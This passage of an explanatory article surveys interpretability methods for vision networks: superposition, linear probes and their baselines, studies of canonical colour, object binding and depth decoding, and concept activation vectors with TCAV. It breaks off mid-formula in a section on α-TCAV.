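# Interpretability Methods for Probing Semantic Structure in Vision Models

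## What does semantic structure in a vision network mean?

A vision network is a neural network that takes an image and computes an output, such as a class label or a summary vector that other software can search. Each layer turns one long list of numbers into another. Training adjusts the network until its outputs score well on some task. Nobody assigns meanings to the intermediate numbers, and any organisation they have is a by-product of training. Interpretability research tries to work out, after training, what these numbers represent.

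Much of this research looks for concepts, which are properties a person can recognise in images, such as "striped", "wheel" or "dog". Researchers mainly find them in three ways. They can name a concept in advance and train a small classifier to detect it in a layer, which is called probing. They can choose one of the network's internal values and collect the images that make it high. Or they can use an algorithm to derive a set of candidate concepts, called a "dictionary", from the internal values alone and name the entries later. These methods differ from attribution heat maps. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) argues that such maps show where in an image a model looks but not what it represents there.

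### From an image to activations

An image enters the network as red, green and blue values for every pixel. In a convolutional network, each layer runs the same set of detectors at every position. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), which focuses on the image classifier GoogLeNet, describes a layer's output as a cube. Two axes give the position in the image, and the third gives the channel, with one channel per detector. A slice through one channel is a coarse map of how strongly that detector responded at each position. A column through all the channels at one position is a vector describing that position.

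An activation is either such a vector or the vector a layer produces for the whole image. A unit is one native coordinate of a layer, called a channel here and a neuron elsewhere.

The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a language model processes words. An image of H by W pixels with patches P pixels wide gives HW/P² patches, so a 224-by-224 image with 16-pixel patches gives 196. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector of fixed length, and the network adds to it a learned vector that marks the patch's position. The sum is called a patch token. The sequence also includes a class token, a vector that doesn't correspond to any patch.

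In each layer, self-attention gives every token a weighted mixture of information from all the others, and a small two-layer network processes each token separately. Both steps add their result to the token's existing vector instead of replacing it. ViT-Base has 12 such layers and uses 768 numbers per token throughout. Its classifier predicts the image's class from the final state of the class token.

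A patch token starts out describing one small square of the image, but attention then mixes in information from other patches. Unlike convolutional layers, attention layers are not restricted to combining information from nearby positions. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) warns that neurons in later layers may respond to things located elsewhere in the original image.

One layer of a vision transformer can produce about 200,000 numbers for a single image. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, studied a transformer that keeps 261 tokens per image, each with 768 numbers. There are 256 patch tokens, one class token and four register tokens, which are extra vectors that belong to no patch.

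### How the networks learn

What a network learns depends partly on what its training rewarded, and three kinds of training recur throughout this subject.

In the oldest kind of training, people label images by class and the network learns to predict the labels. The convolutional network ResNet and the original vision transformer both learned this way, often on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes.

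Image-text matching uses captions from the web instead. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs to move each image's vector toward that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023) changed the scoring rule to produce SigLIP, which *BiCLIP* (2026) describes as treating every image-text pairing as a separate yes-or-no question.

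Self-supervision needs neither labels nor captions. Masked autoencoding hides about 75% of the image and trains the network to fill in the missing pixels (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021, *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*). The DINO family uses self-distillation, in which a student network learns to match the output of a teacher network that receives a different crop of the same image. DINOv2 applied this to a much larger curated collection of images. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) scaled it to 7 billion parameters and added a training phase to repair the patch tokens, whose quality had declined during long runs with large models.

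### Which concepts, how they relate, and where they appear

"Semantic structure" can mean which concepts a network represents, how those concepts relate to each other, or where in the network they are represented. Knowing one of these gives little information about the other two.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* finds channels in GoogLeNet that respond to floppy ears, dog snouts and fur. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors that differ in droopiness, length and surrounding context, so the label "floppy ear" is coarser than what the network computes.

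A list of the concepts a network represents doesn't show how they are related. These relations are geometric, and depend on whether the network stores two concepts along similar, unrelated or opposite directions. A direction is a vector in the space of activations along which a concept may be read or written. In DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found pairs of directions that point almost exactly opposite ways. One pair is white shirts and black shirts, which the network places at opposite ends of a single axis.

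A property's location in a network includes its depth and, in a transformer, its token. GoogLeNet's early layers respond to edges, and its later ones to more complicated shapes and object parts. But the layer where a property's signal is strongest can depend on the test images. *PoseBench* (Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian, 2026) compared 31 trained networks at four depths, testing whether images of an object at similar rotations had similar patch tokens. The signal was strongest at an intermediate layer for clean computer renderings, and at a deeper layer when the queries were real photographs.

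Different types of token also carry different concepts. Fel and colleagues extracted concepts from DINOv2 and found hundreds that were active only on the register tokens, including motion blur and lighting style, and one that was active only on the class token. An analysis of patch tokens alone would have missed all of these.

### Why a unit is often not a concept

A vision network would be easiest to interpret if each unit represented one concept. A layer that applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately treats the units' axes differently from other directions in its activation space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue in *Toy Models of Superposition* that this can encourage concepts to line up with units. Sometimes they do, as with curve detectors in the early layers of convolutional networks.

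Units in a vision network often respond to several unrelated concepts, and such units are called polysemantic. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the well-known example of a vision neuron that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce this. They trained a tiny network to compress lists of 20 made-up features into a layer of 5 units and then reconstruct them. When the features were often nonzero, the network kept the 5 most important and dropped the rest. As nonzero values became rarer, it stored more than 5 features, at first by giving two of them opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

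Polysemantic neurons do not by themselves show that superposition is the cause, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* infers superposition from a transformer neuron that responds to both circles and squares. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a simple reason why this inference can fail. If two concepts each have their own unit and the whole arrangement is rotated by 45 degrees, both units respond to both concepts. The two concept directions are still at right angles, so they do not overlap, and rotating back restores the original code without loss. The circle-and-square neuron is good evidence of polysemanticity, but superposition is a claim about the angles between concept directions, which the responses of one neuron cannot establish.

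### Three concepts in two units

A small case shows how superposition works and what it costs. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use it to store three colours in two numbers. Here the concepts are "striped", "wheel" and "dog", and their directions are unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

- striped = (1, 0)
- wheel = (−1/2, √3/2)
- dog = (−1/2, −√3/2)

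The activation for an image is the sum of the directions of the concepts in the image, each multiplied by the concept's strength. We can read a concept back by taking the dot product of the activation with that concept's direction and replacing any negative result with zero. Networks use the same zeroing operation, called ReLU.

| Image contains (each at strength 1) | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reads "striped" | Reads "wheel" | Reads "dog" |
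|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| striped | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| wheel | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| dog | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| striped and wheel | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each unit responds to more than one concept. Unit 1's activation rises for stripes and falls for wheels and dogs, while unit 2's rises for wheels and falls for dogs. Rotating the triangle would change these responses but not the readings.

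When an image contains only one concept, setting the negative dot products to zero recovers that concept exactly, whatever its strength. For example, a striped image gives three dot products of 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and zeroing the two negative values removes the leakage into the other two concepts.

Two concepts interfere when they appear together. If stripes and a wheel are both present at full strength, each adds 1 to its own reading and −1/2 to the other's, so each reads at half strength. If the wheel is less than half as strong as the stripes, its dot product is negative, and setting negative values to zero erases it.

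That loss comes from the simple readout, since the two numbers still hold the information. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that if at most two concepts are ever active, the activation uniquely determines which ones are active and how strongly. This is no longer guaranteed if all three can be active at once. In their colour version, a dark red and a salmon map to the same point, and in the table, an image of a striped dog with a wheel has the same two numbers as an image containing none of the three.

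The harm from storing extra concepts therefore depends on how often concepts occur together. If most images contain few of the concepts a network can store, collisions are rare and the extra storage does little harm.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis says that real activations have this form on a large scale. Fel and colleagues define it with a dictionary, a set of directions called atoms. Every activation *a*, a vector of *d* numbers, is a weighted sum of the *c* atoms in the dictionary:

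a = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + z_cD_c

Here each D is an atom of length 1 and each z is the weight on it. The hypothesis adds three conditions:

- **More atoms than dimensions:** c is much larger than d.
- **Near-orthogonality:** the dot product of any two different atoms is close to zero, with an absolute value no greater than some small ε.
- **Sparsity:** at most k of the weights are nonzero for any one activation, where k is much smaller than c.

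Some authors use the name for a weaker claim. Shi and colleagues require only that activations are approximately sums of concept directions, each weighted by how strongly its concept is present. They set no condition on the number or spacing of the directions, so evidence for their claim is not enough to support the full one.

The toy case meets the conditions poorly because its three atoms overlap by 1/2, which is far from orthogonal. But no arrangement of three atoms in two dimensions does better. By a standard result, the Welch bound, the largest overlap among *c* unit vectors in *d* dimensions is at least √((c − d)/(d(c − 1))), which is exactly 1/2 for three vectors in the plane.

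The lower bound on the largest cosine similarity between directions is much smaller in high dimensions. Fel and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few atoms, to fit a dictionary of 32,000 atoms to DINOv2's 768-dimensional tokens, allowing 8 active atoms per token. For those sizes the bound is about 0.036, an angle of roughly 88 degrees, so a space of 768 dimensions may have room for tens of thousands of directions that barely interfere. The evidence from DINOv2 is mixed on whether trained vision networks arrange their concepts this way.

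### Decodable, represented, used

A report that a network "has" the concept "striped" could mean any of three things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim about a concept such as "striped" is that it is decodable, meaning that a decoder given the activation can predict whether the image is striped better than a guess made without it. A stronger claim is that a particular feature represents the concept. A feature is anything inside the network that one can treat as a single variable, such as a unit or a direction. It must track the stripes themselves, not something that tends to appear with them in photographs, like the grassland behind a zebra. The strongest claim is that the network uses the concept, so that changing the feature changes the output in the way one would expect from changing the concept.

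Shi and colleagues divide the same range into six levels, from information present in the activation up to an account that correctly predicts behaviour it was not fitted to. (They call the lowest level "representation", which is weaker than the sense of "represents" here.) Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, similarly distinguish methods that record associations from methods that intervene. Associations can support a claim that a concept is decodable, but however many images they cover, they cannot establish that the network uses it. That requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing the image or the activation and measuring the effect.

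Even failure to decode a concept is hard to interpret, because it depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues consider two concepts that share one unit, one raising its value by 1 and the other lowering it by 1. If each occurs independently in 1% of images, a decoder that sets negative values to zero is wrong only when both occur together, and it accounts for about 99% of the variation in each concept. The best linear decoder accounts for 50%, and making the concepts rarer does not improve that figure. Someone who tried only the linear decoder might conclude that the network stored both concepts poorly.

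Successfully reading information from a network can also mislead, because the network may not use that information. Most of the networks in PoseBench were not trained with any signal about object pose, and many training objectives reward a network for ignoring pose-related changes. Yeasmin and colleagues could still match images to renderings of the same object at similar rotations by comparing patch tokens, although how well this worked varied between networks. The matches show that the tokens contained pose information, but the comparison does not test whether any of the networks relied on it to produce their output.

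## Can a known concept be read from a layer?

Probing tests whether a concept chosen in advance, such as "striped", can be decoded from a layer's activations. The usual tool is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on those activations for a set of labelled images.

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, which take readings without affecting what they measure.

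### Fitting a probe

To probe for "striped", a researcher would:

1. Freeze the network, so that fitting the probe cannot change the activations.
2. Run the labelled images through the network and reduce one layer's output to a single vector per image, usually by averaging the patch tokens. This reduction is called pooling.
3. Fit a linear classifier to the vectors from some of the images.
4. Measure its accuracy on images it was not fitted to.
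5. Repeat with a new probe at every layer.

For a yes-or-no concept the classifier is a logistic regression. If x is the pooled activation, the probe's estimate that the image is striped is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here w is a vector with one weight for each number in x, and b is a constant. The dot product w·x measures how far the activation lies along the direction w, and the rest of the formula turns that into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe means choosing the w and b that minimise

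−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

where y is 1 for striped images and 0 for the others. The sum is large when the probe makes confident mistakes. The last term, called regularisation, penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit accidents of the training images. For a concept with several values, such as ten colours, the probe learns a set of weights for each value. For a quantity such as distance, it predicts a number instead of a probability.

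A probe on a 768-number activation has only 769 parameters. Fitting it is also a convex problem, so the procedure cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

Alain and Bengio fitted linear probes after each of the 16 main blocks of ResNet-50 to predict ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The probes' error fell at almost every step, from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last. A linear probe measures how easily a linear rule can extract information, which can improve even while the total amount of information shrinks. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output, so it cannot add information about the image, but it can make the existing information easier to extract. Alain and Bengio give the example of a photograph of a lion. A printout of the file's raw bytes contains everything in the picture, but nobody could quickly recognise the lion from it.

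Pooling affects what a probe can find. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, used a driving simulator to render street scenes that differed in only one respect, such as whether a pedestrian was present or which way they were facing. Averaging over all patches worked well for presence, but it discards each patch's position, so a low score for orientation would not rule out that the arrangement of the patches encoded it. Theodoridis and colleagues therefore also averaged the left and right regions of the image separately and gave the probe both vectors. This made some spatial concepts readable, mainly when the object was close to the camera.

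### What a score has to beat

If 90% of the test images have no stripes, a probe that always predicts "no stripes" is 90% accurate. A probe's accuracy is therefore informative only if it beats the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always predicting the most common answer. When tasks have different numbers of possible answers, Theodoridis and colleagues rescale accuracy as (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance), so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. On this scale, 60% accuracy becomes 0.5 with five equally common answers and 0.2 with two.

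A probe can beat the majority baseline even on an untrained network, because random weights preserve much of the information in the image. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Researchers can control for this by running the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights and crediting only the difference between the two scores to training.

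A probe may also memorise the answers. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang, working on language models, proposed control tasks to detect this. They gave each word a random label, which a probe could learn only by memorising it, and defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. A vision version might assign each object class a random colour, so that every banana is labelled purple. If a probe did almost as well on these labels as on the true ones, its accuracy on the true ones would be weak evidence that the layer encodes colour.

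Holding out whole object classes is another way to address this concern. A probe trained on photographs of bananas can correctly label other bananas "yellow" just by recognizing them as bananas. When all the banana photographs are kept for the test set, the probe has to rely on something that bananas share with other yellow things to label them correctly.

Researchers compare linear probes with nonlinear ones, usually small neural networks. A nonlinear probe can find information that a linear one misses. But it can also do much of the computation itself, so its success shows less about how the vision model has arranged the information.

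### Canonical colour

A person looking at a black-and-white photograph of a banana can still say that bananas are usually yellow. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva, 2026) tested whether an object's usual, or "canonical", colour can be decoded from a vision network when the image has no colour.

A probe can get "yellow" from the yellow pixels of a banana even if the network has learned nothing about bananas, so colour images could not have shown whether the network associates bananas with yellow. Colour is an unusually convenient concept to test because removing it from an image leaves the object's shape and texture.

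Chen and colleagues collected up to five images for each of 708 object classes and labelled each class with one of ten colours, mostly using structured data from Wikidata. They limited Pokémon to 50 classes because Pokémon made up so much of the Wikidata material. White was the most common colour, with 99 classes, so the majority baseline was 13.98%. They trained regularised linear probes on averaged patch tokens from every layer of five encoders: CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2, a masked autoencoder and Swin-V2, a transformer that processes the image in stages. They tested each probe on classes absent from its training data.

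Converting an image to grayscale removes its hues but leaves brightness as a clue, since white things tend to be brighter than black ones. Chen and colleagues therefore also equalised each image's histogram, which spreads its brightness values across the whole range. Under this strictest control, accuracy at the best layer ranged from 40.2% for Swin-V2 to 43.8% for DINOv2. DINOv2 had scored about 77% with colour images, so a large part of that score came from visible colour. Its accuracy under the strictest control was still about three times the majority baseline.

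To check whether any trace of the surface colour had survived the conversion, Chen and colleagues took an existing set of images of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and converted those to grayscale too. A probe trained to predict the new surface colour scored close to its majority baseline. Probes for the canonical colour scored well above theirs on both the recoloured and the original images. The remaining signal therefore depended on what the object was, not on its surface colour in the picture.

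Accuracy also rose with model size across four versions of DINOv2, from 41.8% at 22 million parameters to 43.8%, 46.0% and then 48.0% at 1.1 billion. But the 95% confidence interval for the second-smallest model runs from 37.0% to 50.7%, which covers all four scores. The steady increase suggests a real trend, but its size is very uncertain.

It is less clear what information the probes were using. Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes to identify the object, then compared each colour prediction with the canonical colour of the predicted object. In the later layers of every encoder except the masked autoencoder, the two matched about 55–65% of the time. Much of the colour signal is therefore associated with object identity. Texture and material also remain in grayscale images, and a probe could learn that leafy textures are usually green. Chen and colleagues accept such cues as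 part of what makes an object recognisable. They compared the encoders with a majority guess and not with untrained networks, so their scores don't separate learned knowledge of objects from texture that any network would pass on.

### Boundaries and depth, layer by layer

*From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026) probed a ViT-B/16 trained only to classify images, and also included untrained networks. Each probe read one patch token at a time. One set predicted whether an object boundary crossed the patch, and another predicted the patch's average distance from the camera in indoor scenes. The boundary score is average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of the patches and about 0.34 for a random one, since 34% of the test patches contained a boundary. The depth score is the average error in metres, so lower is better.

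| Layer | Boundary, trained | Boundary, untrained | Depth error, trained | Depth error, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input to the first block) | 0.456 | 0.392 | 1.13 m | 1.20 m |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.601 | 0.88 m | 1.11 m |
| 6 | 0.832 | 0.599 | 0.88 m | 1.09 m |
| 8 | 0.803 | 0.599 | 0.88 m | 1.12 m |
| 12 (last) | 0.617 | 0.593 | 0.99 m | 1.09 m |

The trained network's boundary score of 0.833 is far above the 0.34 of a random ranking, but a network with random weights (the untrained columns) achieves about half of that improvement. At the last layer, the trained network scores barely higher on boundaries than the untrained one, so probing only that layer would miss almost everything that training added.

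Sanghavi reports that depth error is 23% lower than a random-weight baseline of about 1.07 m. The best trained error, 0.875 m, is 18% lower than that baseline and 22% lower than the error of the untrained network at the same layer (layer 8). The reported 23% is therefore slightly too high on either comparison.

The evidence is weak for the study's main claim, that boundaries become readable two or three layers before depth. Boundary scores peak at layer 5, but the depth error is the same at layers 5 and 8, to the precision reported. With nonlinear probes the delay disappears, because boundaries peak at layers 6 and 7 and depth at layer 6.

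The nonlinear probe had about 197,000 parameters and the linear probe had 769, yet the nonlinear probe's best depth error was worse, at 0.92 m. On boundaries, the nonlinear probe scored 0.826 and the linear probe 0.833. Sanghavi concludes that the depth information is mainly linear and that the larger probe overfitted. That is plausible, but the result doesn't rule out further nonlinear information. A nonlinear probe of this size could closely imitate the linear one, so its worse performance is probably due to the fitting, which used only 675 training images. With more data, it might have found information that the linear probe missed.

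### Do two patches belong to the same object?

A linear probe can be the wrong tool for concepts that are relations. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from pairs of patch tokens whether both patches belonged to the same object.

Suppose a linear probe has to tell whether two patches belong to the same object. If it treats both patches alike, it gives each one a score and adds the scores. Now suppose an image has two objects, and patches on one have the value +1 along some direction while patches on the other have −1. Two patches from the same object add up to +2 or −2, and two from different objects add up to 0. No single threshold can separate 0 from both +2 and −2. Multiplying the two values solves the problem, since the product is +1 for the same object and −1 for different ones.

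Li and colleagues therefore used a quadratic probe, which multiplies the numbers in one token by the numbers in the other and takes a weighted sum of the products. Self-attention also compares tokens through products, so later layers could in principle use information in this form.

The quadratic probe reached 90.2% accuracy on DINOv2-Large and consistently beat the linear probe from the middle layers onward. Always answering "different" scored 72.6%, and a threshold on the distance between the two activation vectors scored 77.16%. How the vision model was trained made a large difference. Among other transformers of similar size, one trained on class labels reached 84.2%, CLIP 82.9% and a masked autoencoder 76.3%, so the transformer architecture alone is evidently not enough to produce a strong signal.

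Results vary considerably around the 90.2% average. In *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, Singal (2026) points out that two random patches from the same object are usually close together, so a probe can score well while rarely being tested on distant pairs. For patches from the same object, Singal's probe was right 97.5% of the time when the object covered two to four patches, but only 61.6% of the time when it covered 64 or more. Distance explained most of this drop. In DINOv3, the probe's average probability for "same object" fell from 0.74 for neighbouring patches to about 0.5 for the most distant pairs on the largest objects.

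Closeness was only part of the explanation. The probe was also 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class, such as two cars, than two objects of different classes. Thresholding the similarity of the two activations instead gave a gap about half as large. The probe therefore seems to rely partly on the kind of object each patch shows, as well as on which individual object the patch belongs to.

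(Singal calls one of the probes "linear" although it uses products of matching coordinates. Li and colleagues count the same design as quadratic, so the two studies' "linear" results are not comparable.)

### Reading taste from a photograph

Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025) tested a much wider range of concepts in *Seeing What Tastes Good*. They took 1,854 kinds of object and 278 attributes, including "has 4 legs", "is dangerous" and "tastes good", and had GPT-4o label every pair of object and attribute. For each kind of object, they averaged the last-layer activations over its images. They fitted a separate logistic regression for each attribute, without regularisation, and tested it on kinds of object not used to fit it.

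They scored the probes with F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true cases found, then subtracted the score expected from random guessing. They call the result selectivity and cite Hewitt and Liang, but it corrects only for chance. Hewitt and Liang subtract the score of a probe trained on random labels, which also corrects for memorisation.

On this scale SigLIP scored 50.1, CLIP 48.4, Swin-V2 47.0, DINOv2 44.5 and a masked autoencoder 35.6. An untrained SigLIP scored 15.4, almost a third of the trained model's score.

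Photographs don't show how things taste, so the probes for taste must have relied on something else. Oneata and colleagues point out that the things that taste good are all foods, and food is easy to recognise by sight. They found that attributes confined to a single broad category, such as food or animals, tended to get higher scores, with a correlation of 0.59 for CLIP and 0.34 even for the untrained SigLIP. A high score for "tastes good" may therefore mean only that "food" is decodable. A stricter test would use only foods and check whether the probe could tell the tasty ones from the rest.

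Oneata and colleagues mistakenly describe the Swin-V2 model they tested as self-supervised. *Swin Transformer V2* (2021) describes a self-supervised stage only for its giant model, which they did not test. Hugging Face's download page for the version they did test, *swinv2_large_window12_192.ms_in22k*, lists it as an image classifier. Because Swin-V2 beat a network trained on class labels, they suggest that such labels harm the learning of human-like attributes. But both networks had learned from labels, so the comparison is no evidence that labels do harm.

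### What high and low scores justify

If a probe scores high on held-out classes, and well above a probe on an untrained network, researchers can conclude that training made the concept, or something that reliably accompanies it, easy to extract from that layer. The taste probes show how important the second possibility can be. A high score does not show whether the network uses the information. Because probes learn from labels, researchers can also use their scores as a rough upper bound when evaluating dictionaries learned without labels.

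A low score shows only that one kind of probe, with one kind of pooling and a limited amount of data, failed to find the concept. Chen and colleagues found an example in mPLUG-Owl, a vision-language model whose developers had further trained CLIP's image encoder. They probed both versions for object identity, using grayscale images of their 708 classes. The original encoder scored 64.4% at its best layer and the retrained one 7.0%, as if further training had removed most of what the encoder could recognise.

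The same kind of probe then reached 57.5% inside mPLUG-Owl's language model. Most of the recovery had already happened in the module connecting the encoder to the language model. That module receives the image only through the encoder, so the encoder's output must still have contained the information, in a form that a linear probe on averaged patch tokens could not read.

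## Does the network use a concept that can be read from it?

A probe can find stripes in a layer even if nothing later in the network depends on them. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which estimates how the score for a class such as "zebra" would change if the layer's activation moved slightly in the direction of a concept such as "striped".

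### From a direction to a TCAV score

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in one layer's activations that is meant to represent a concept. To get a CAV for "striped", a researcher fits a linear probe that separates pictures of striped things from random pictures. The CAV is the probe's weight vector, which points from the random side of the boundary to the striped side. In one test, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures per concept.

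The next step brings in the rest of the network. Let a be the activation for an image x, let h(a) be the zebra score that the later layers compute from it, and let v be the CAV scaled to length 1. The derivative of the score along the CAV is

S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

where ∇h(a) is the gradient, which lists how fast the score changes with each unit. If S(x) is positive, a small step along v raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which S(x) is positive. A score near 1 suggests that the concept consistently favours the class, a score near 0 that it consistently counts against it, and a score near 0.5 that it has no consistent effect.

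Suppose five zebra images have derivatives of 0.4, 0.1, −0.2, 0.3 and 0.05. Four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. If a different set of random pictures changes the CAV and lowers every derivative by 0.06, the last one becomes −0.01 and the score drops to 0.6. The score also doesn't measure how much stripes matter, because it depends only on the signs of the derivatives. Dividing the original derivatives by a thousand would still give 0.8.

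Any two sets of pictures produce a CAV, even two random ones, so Kim and colleagues refit the CAV many times, typically 500, with new random pictures each time. They keep a result only if a t-test shows that the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. In GoogLeNet, this removed a high score for "dotted" on zebras. The test helps rule out results caused by accidents in the random pictures, but it doesn't catch flaws in the concept pictures. For example, if most of the striped things stand on grass, every refit may pick up grass.

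Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on networks where they roughly knew how much each one relied on the picture or the caption. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, and varied how often the captions were wrong. Testing the networks on pictures without captions showed how much each one relied on the picture itself. TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely followed these results. Fifty people who looked at heat maps from two of the networks identified the more important cue only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test was fairly easy for TCAV because a photograph and a caption have little in common.

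### Reading and writing use different directions

TCAV assumes that the direction that best detects a concept is also the direction in which the activation moves when the concept changes. This assumption can fail even in a layer with two units, such as one whose activation is (c + n, n), where c is the strength of the concept and n is unrelated noise.

We read c by subtracting the second unit from the first, which is a dot product with (1, −1). We write c, meaning we raise it by 1 and leave n unchanged, by adding (1, 0). The reading and writing directions are 45 degrees apart. In general, the reading direction must be perpendicular to the noise direction, here (1, 1), and its dot product with the writing direction must be 1 (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025, *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*).

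An ordinary CAV is a reader, but the effect of changing a concept depends on the writer. Suppose the class score is −n, so the concept has no effect on it. The gradient is then (0, −1). Its dot product with the reader is positive for every image, so the TCAV score is 1, the maximum, even though its dot product with the writer is 0. Refitting the CAV with new random pictures would not reveal the mistake, because each new CAV would also be a reader.

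Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, proposed estimating the writer instead. Their covariance-based CAV, which they call a pattern-CAV, is

v = cov(a, t) / var(t)

where t is the concept label. Each entry measures how one unit varies with the concept. In the example, the first unit varies with c and the second does not, as long as n is independent of c, so the formula gives (1, 0). For yes-or-no labels, the result points from the average activation without the concept to the average activation with it.

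To test this, Pahde and colleagues made pairs of images with and without a concept and took the difference between their activations as the true direction. They used skin photographs with added timestamps, hand X-rays with altered brightness, and computer-generated birds. In the convolutional network VGG16, covariance-based CAVs were closer to the true direction than ordinary CAVs at all 13 convolutional layers on all three datasets. Ordinary CAVs were better at separating images with the concept from images without it, as expected of classifiers trained to do so, and Pahde and colleagues still recommend them for detecting concepts.

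The birds also made it possible to check TCAV itself. Each of ten classes had one defining part, such as a particular wing, and the other parts were random, so a classifier had to use the defining part. That part's TCAV score should therefore be far from 0.5. Covariance-based CAVs gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible in all three networks tested, while ordinary CAVs did so only in ResNet18. In that network, every kind of CAV got a perfect result even though the CAVs did not locate the parts well, so a perfect TCAV score is weak evidence that the direction is right.

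Stronger regularisation can move an ordinary CAV from reader towards writer. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) showed in *Concept Activation Vectors* that ridge regression, a common way to fit an ordinary CAV, approaches the covariance-based direction as regularisation increases, if the two sets of pictures are the same size.

### How much depends on the chosen images

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, worked out how much a CAV changes when the random pictures change. Its variance, summed over all units, falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures. Their experiments on images, tables and text confirmed this.

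The TCAV score often did not settle in the same way. Its variance fell at first and then levelled off, which Wenkmann and Garreau attribute to images whose derivatives are close to zero. If an image's true derivative is exactly zero, its estimate comes out positive about half the time, however precise the CAV is. If the derivative is small but nonzero, the sign of the estimate should settle eventually, so the plateau may not be permanent. But their main experiments used up to 300 random pictures per CAV, and in most settings that was too few to get past the plateau. They recommend averaging the scores from several CAVs, each fitted with a modest number of random pictures.

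The choice of comparison pictures also makes manipulation possible. Schnoor and colleagues chose a sign for each of three image classes and searched for a CAV that would push the derivatives of each class away from that sign. Different choices of sign produced different TCAV scores for the same ResNet-18. They carried out the attack directly in activation space, so it is a worst case and does not measure how much the scores vary in honest use.

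CAVs for the same concept can point in very different directions depending on which example pictures are used, even when the pictures are chosen honestly. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) fitted CAVs for 32 concepts in one scene classifier, first with pictures from the ADE20k collection and then with pictures from Pascal. Both sets detected their concepts well, with average scores of 92.0 and 88.1 on a scale where chance is 50 and perfection is 100. But the two CAVs for the same concept were nearly perpendicular on average. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.078 according to the paper's text and 0.087 according to its table.

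Good readers of the same concept can differ because their collections contain different distractions, so the difference does not mean that the network represents the concept in two unrelated ways. In the two-unit example, if n never varies in one collection of pictures, then (1, 3) reads c there just as well as (1, −1) does, although the two directions have a negative cosine similarity. A TCAV score computed with such a reader therefore depends on both the network and the collection. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing concept pictures that resemble the network's training data.

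They also found that the concepts in an explanation are often harder to learn than the class they are meant to explain. One method explained "bathroom" with "toilet", "shower", "countertop", "bathtub" and "screen door", all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom". This casts doubt on the idea that the network first recognises a toilet and a shower and then concludes that it is looking at a bathroom. However, the comparison was uneven because the scene classifier was fully trained on its classes, while a linear classifier had to read the concepts from the frozen activations of a network trained on ImageNet. Some of the concepts might have been easier to learn under equal conditions.

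### Replacing the yes-or-no vote

In a later paper, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, address the instability by making each image's vote gradual. In TCAV an image votes 1 if its derivative is positive and 0 otherwise. In α-TCAV its vote is

Φ(κ S(x) / τ(x))

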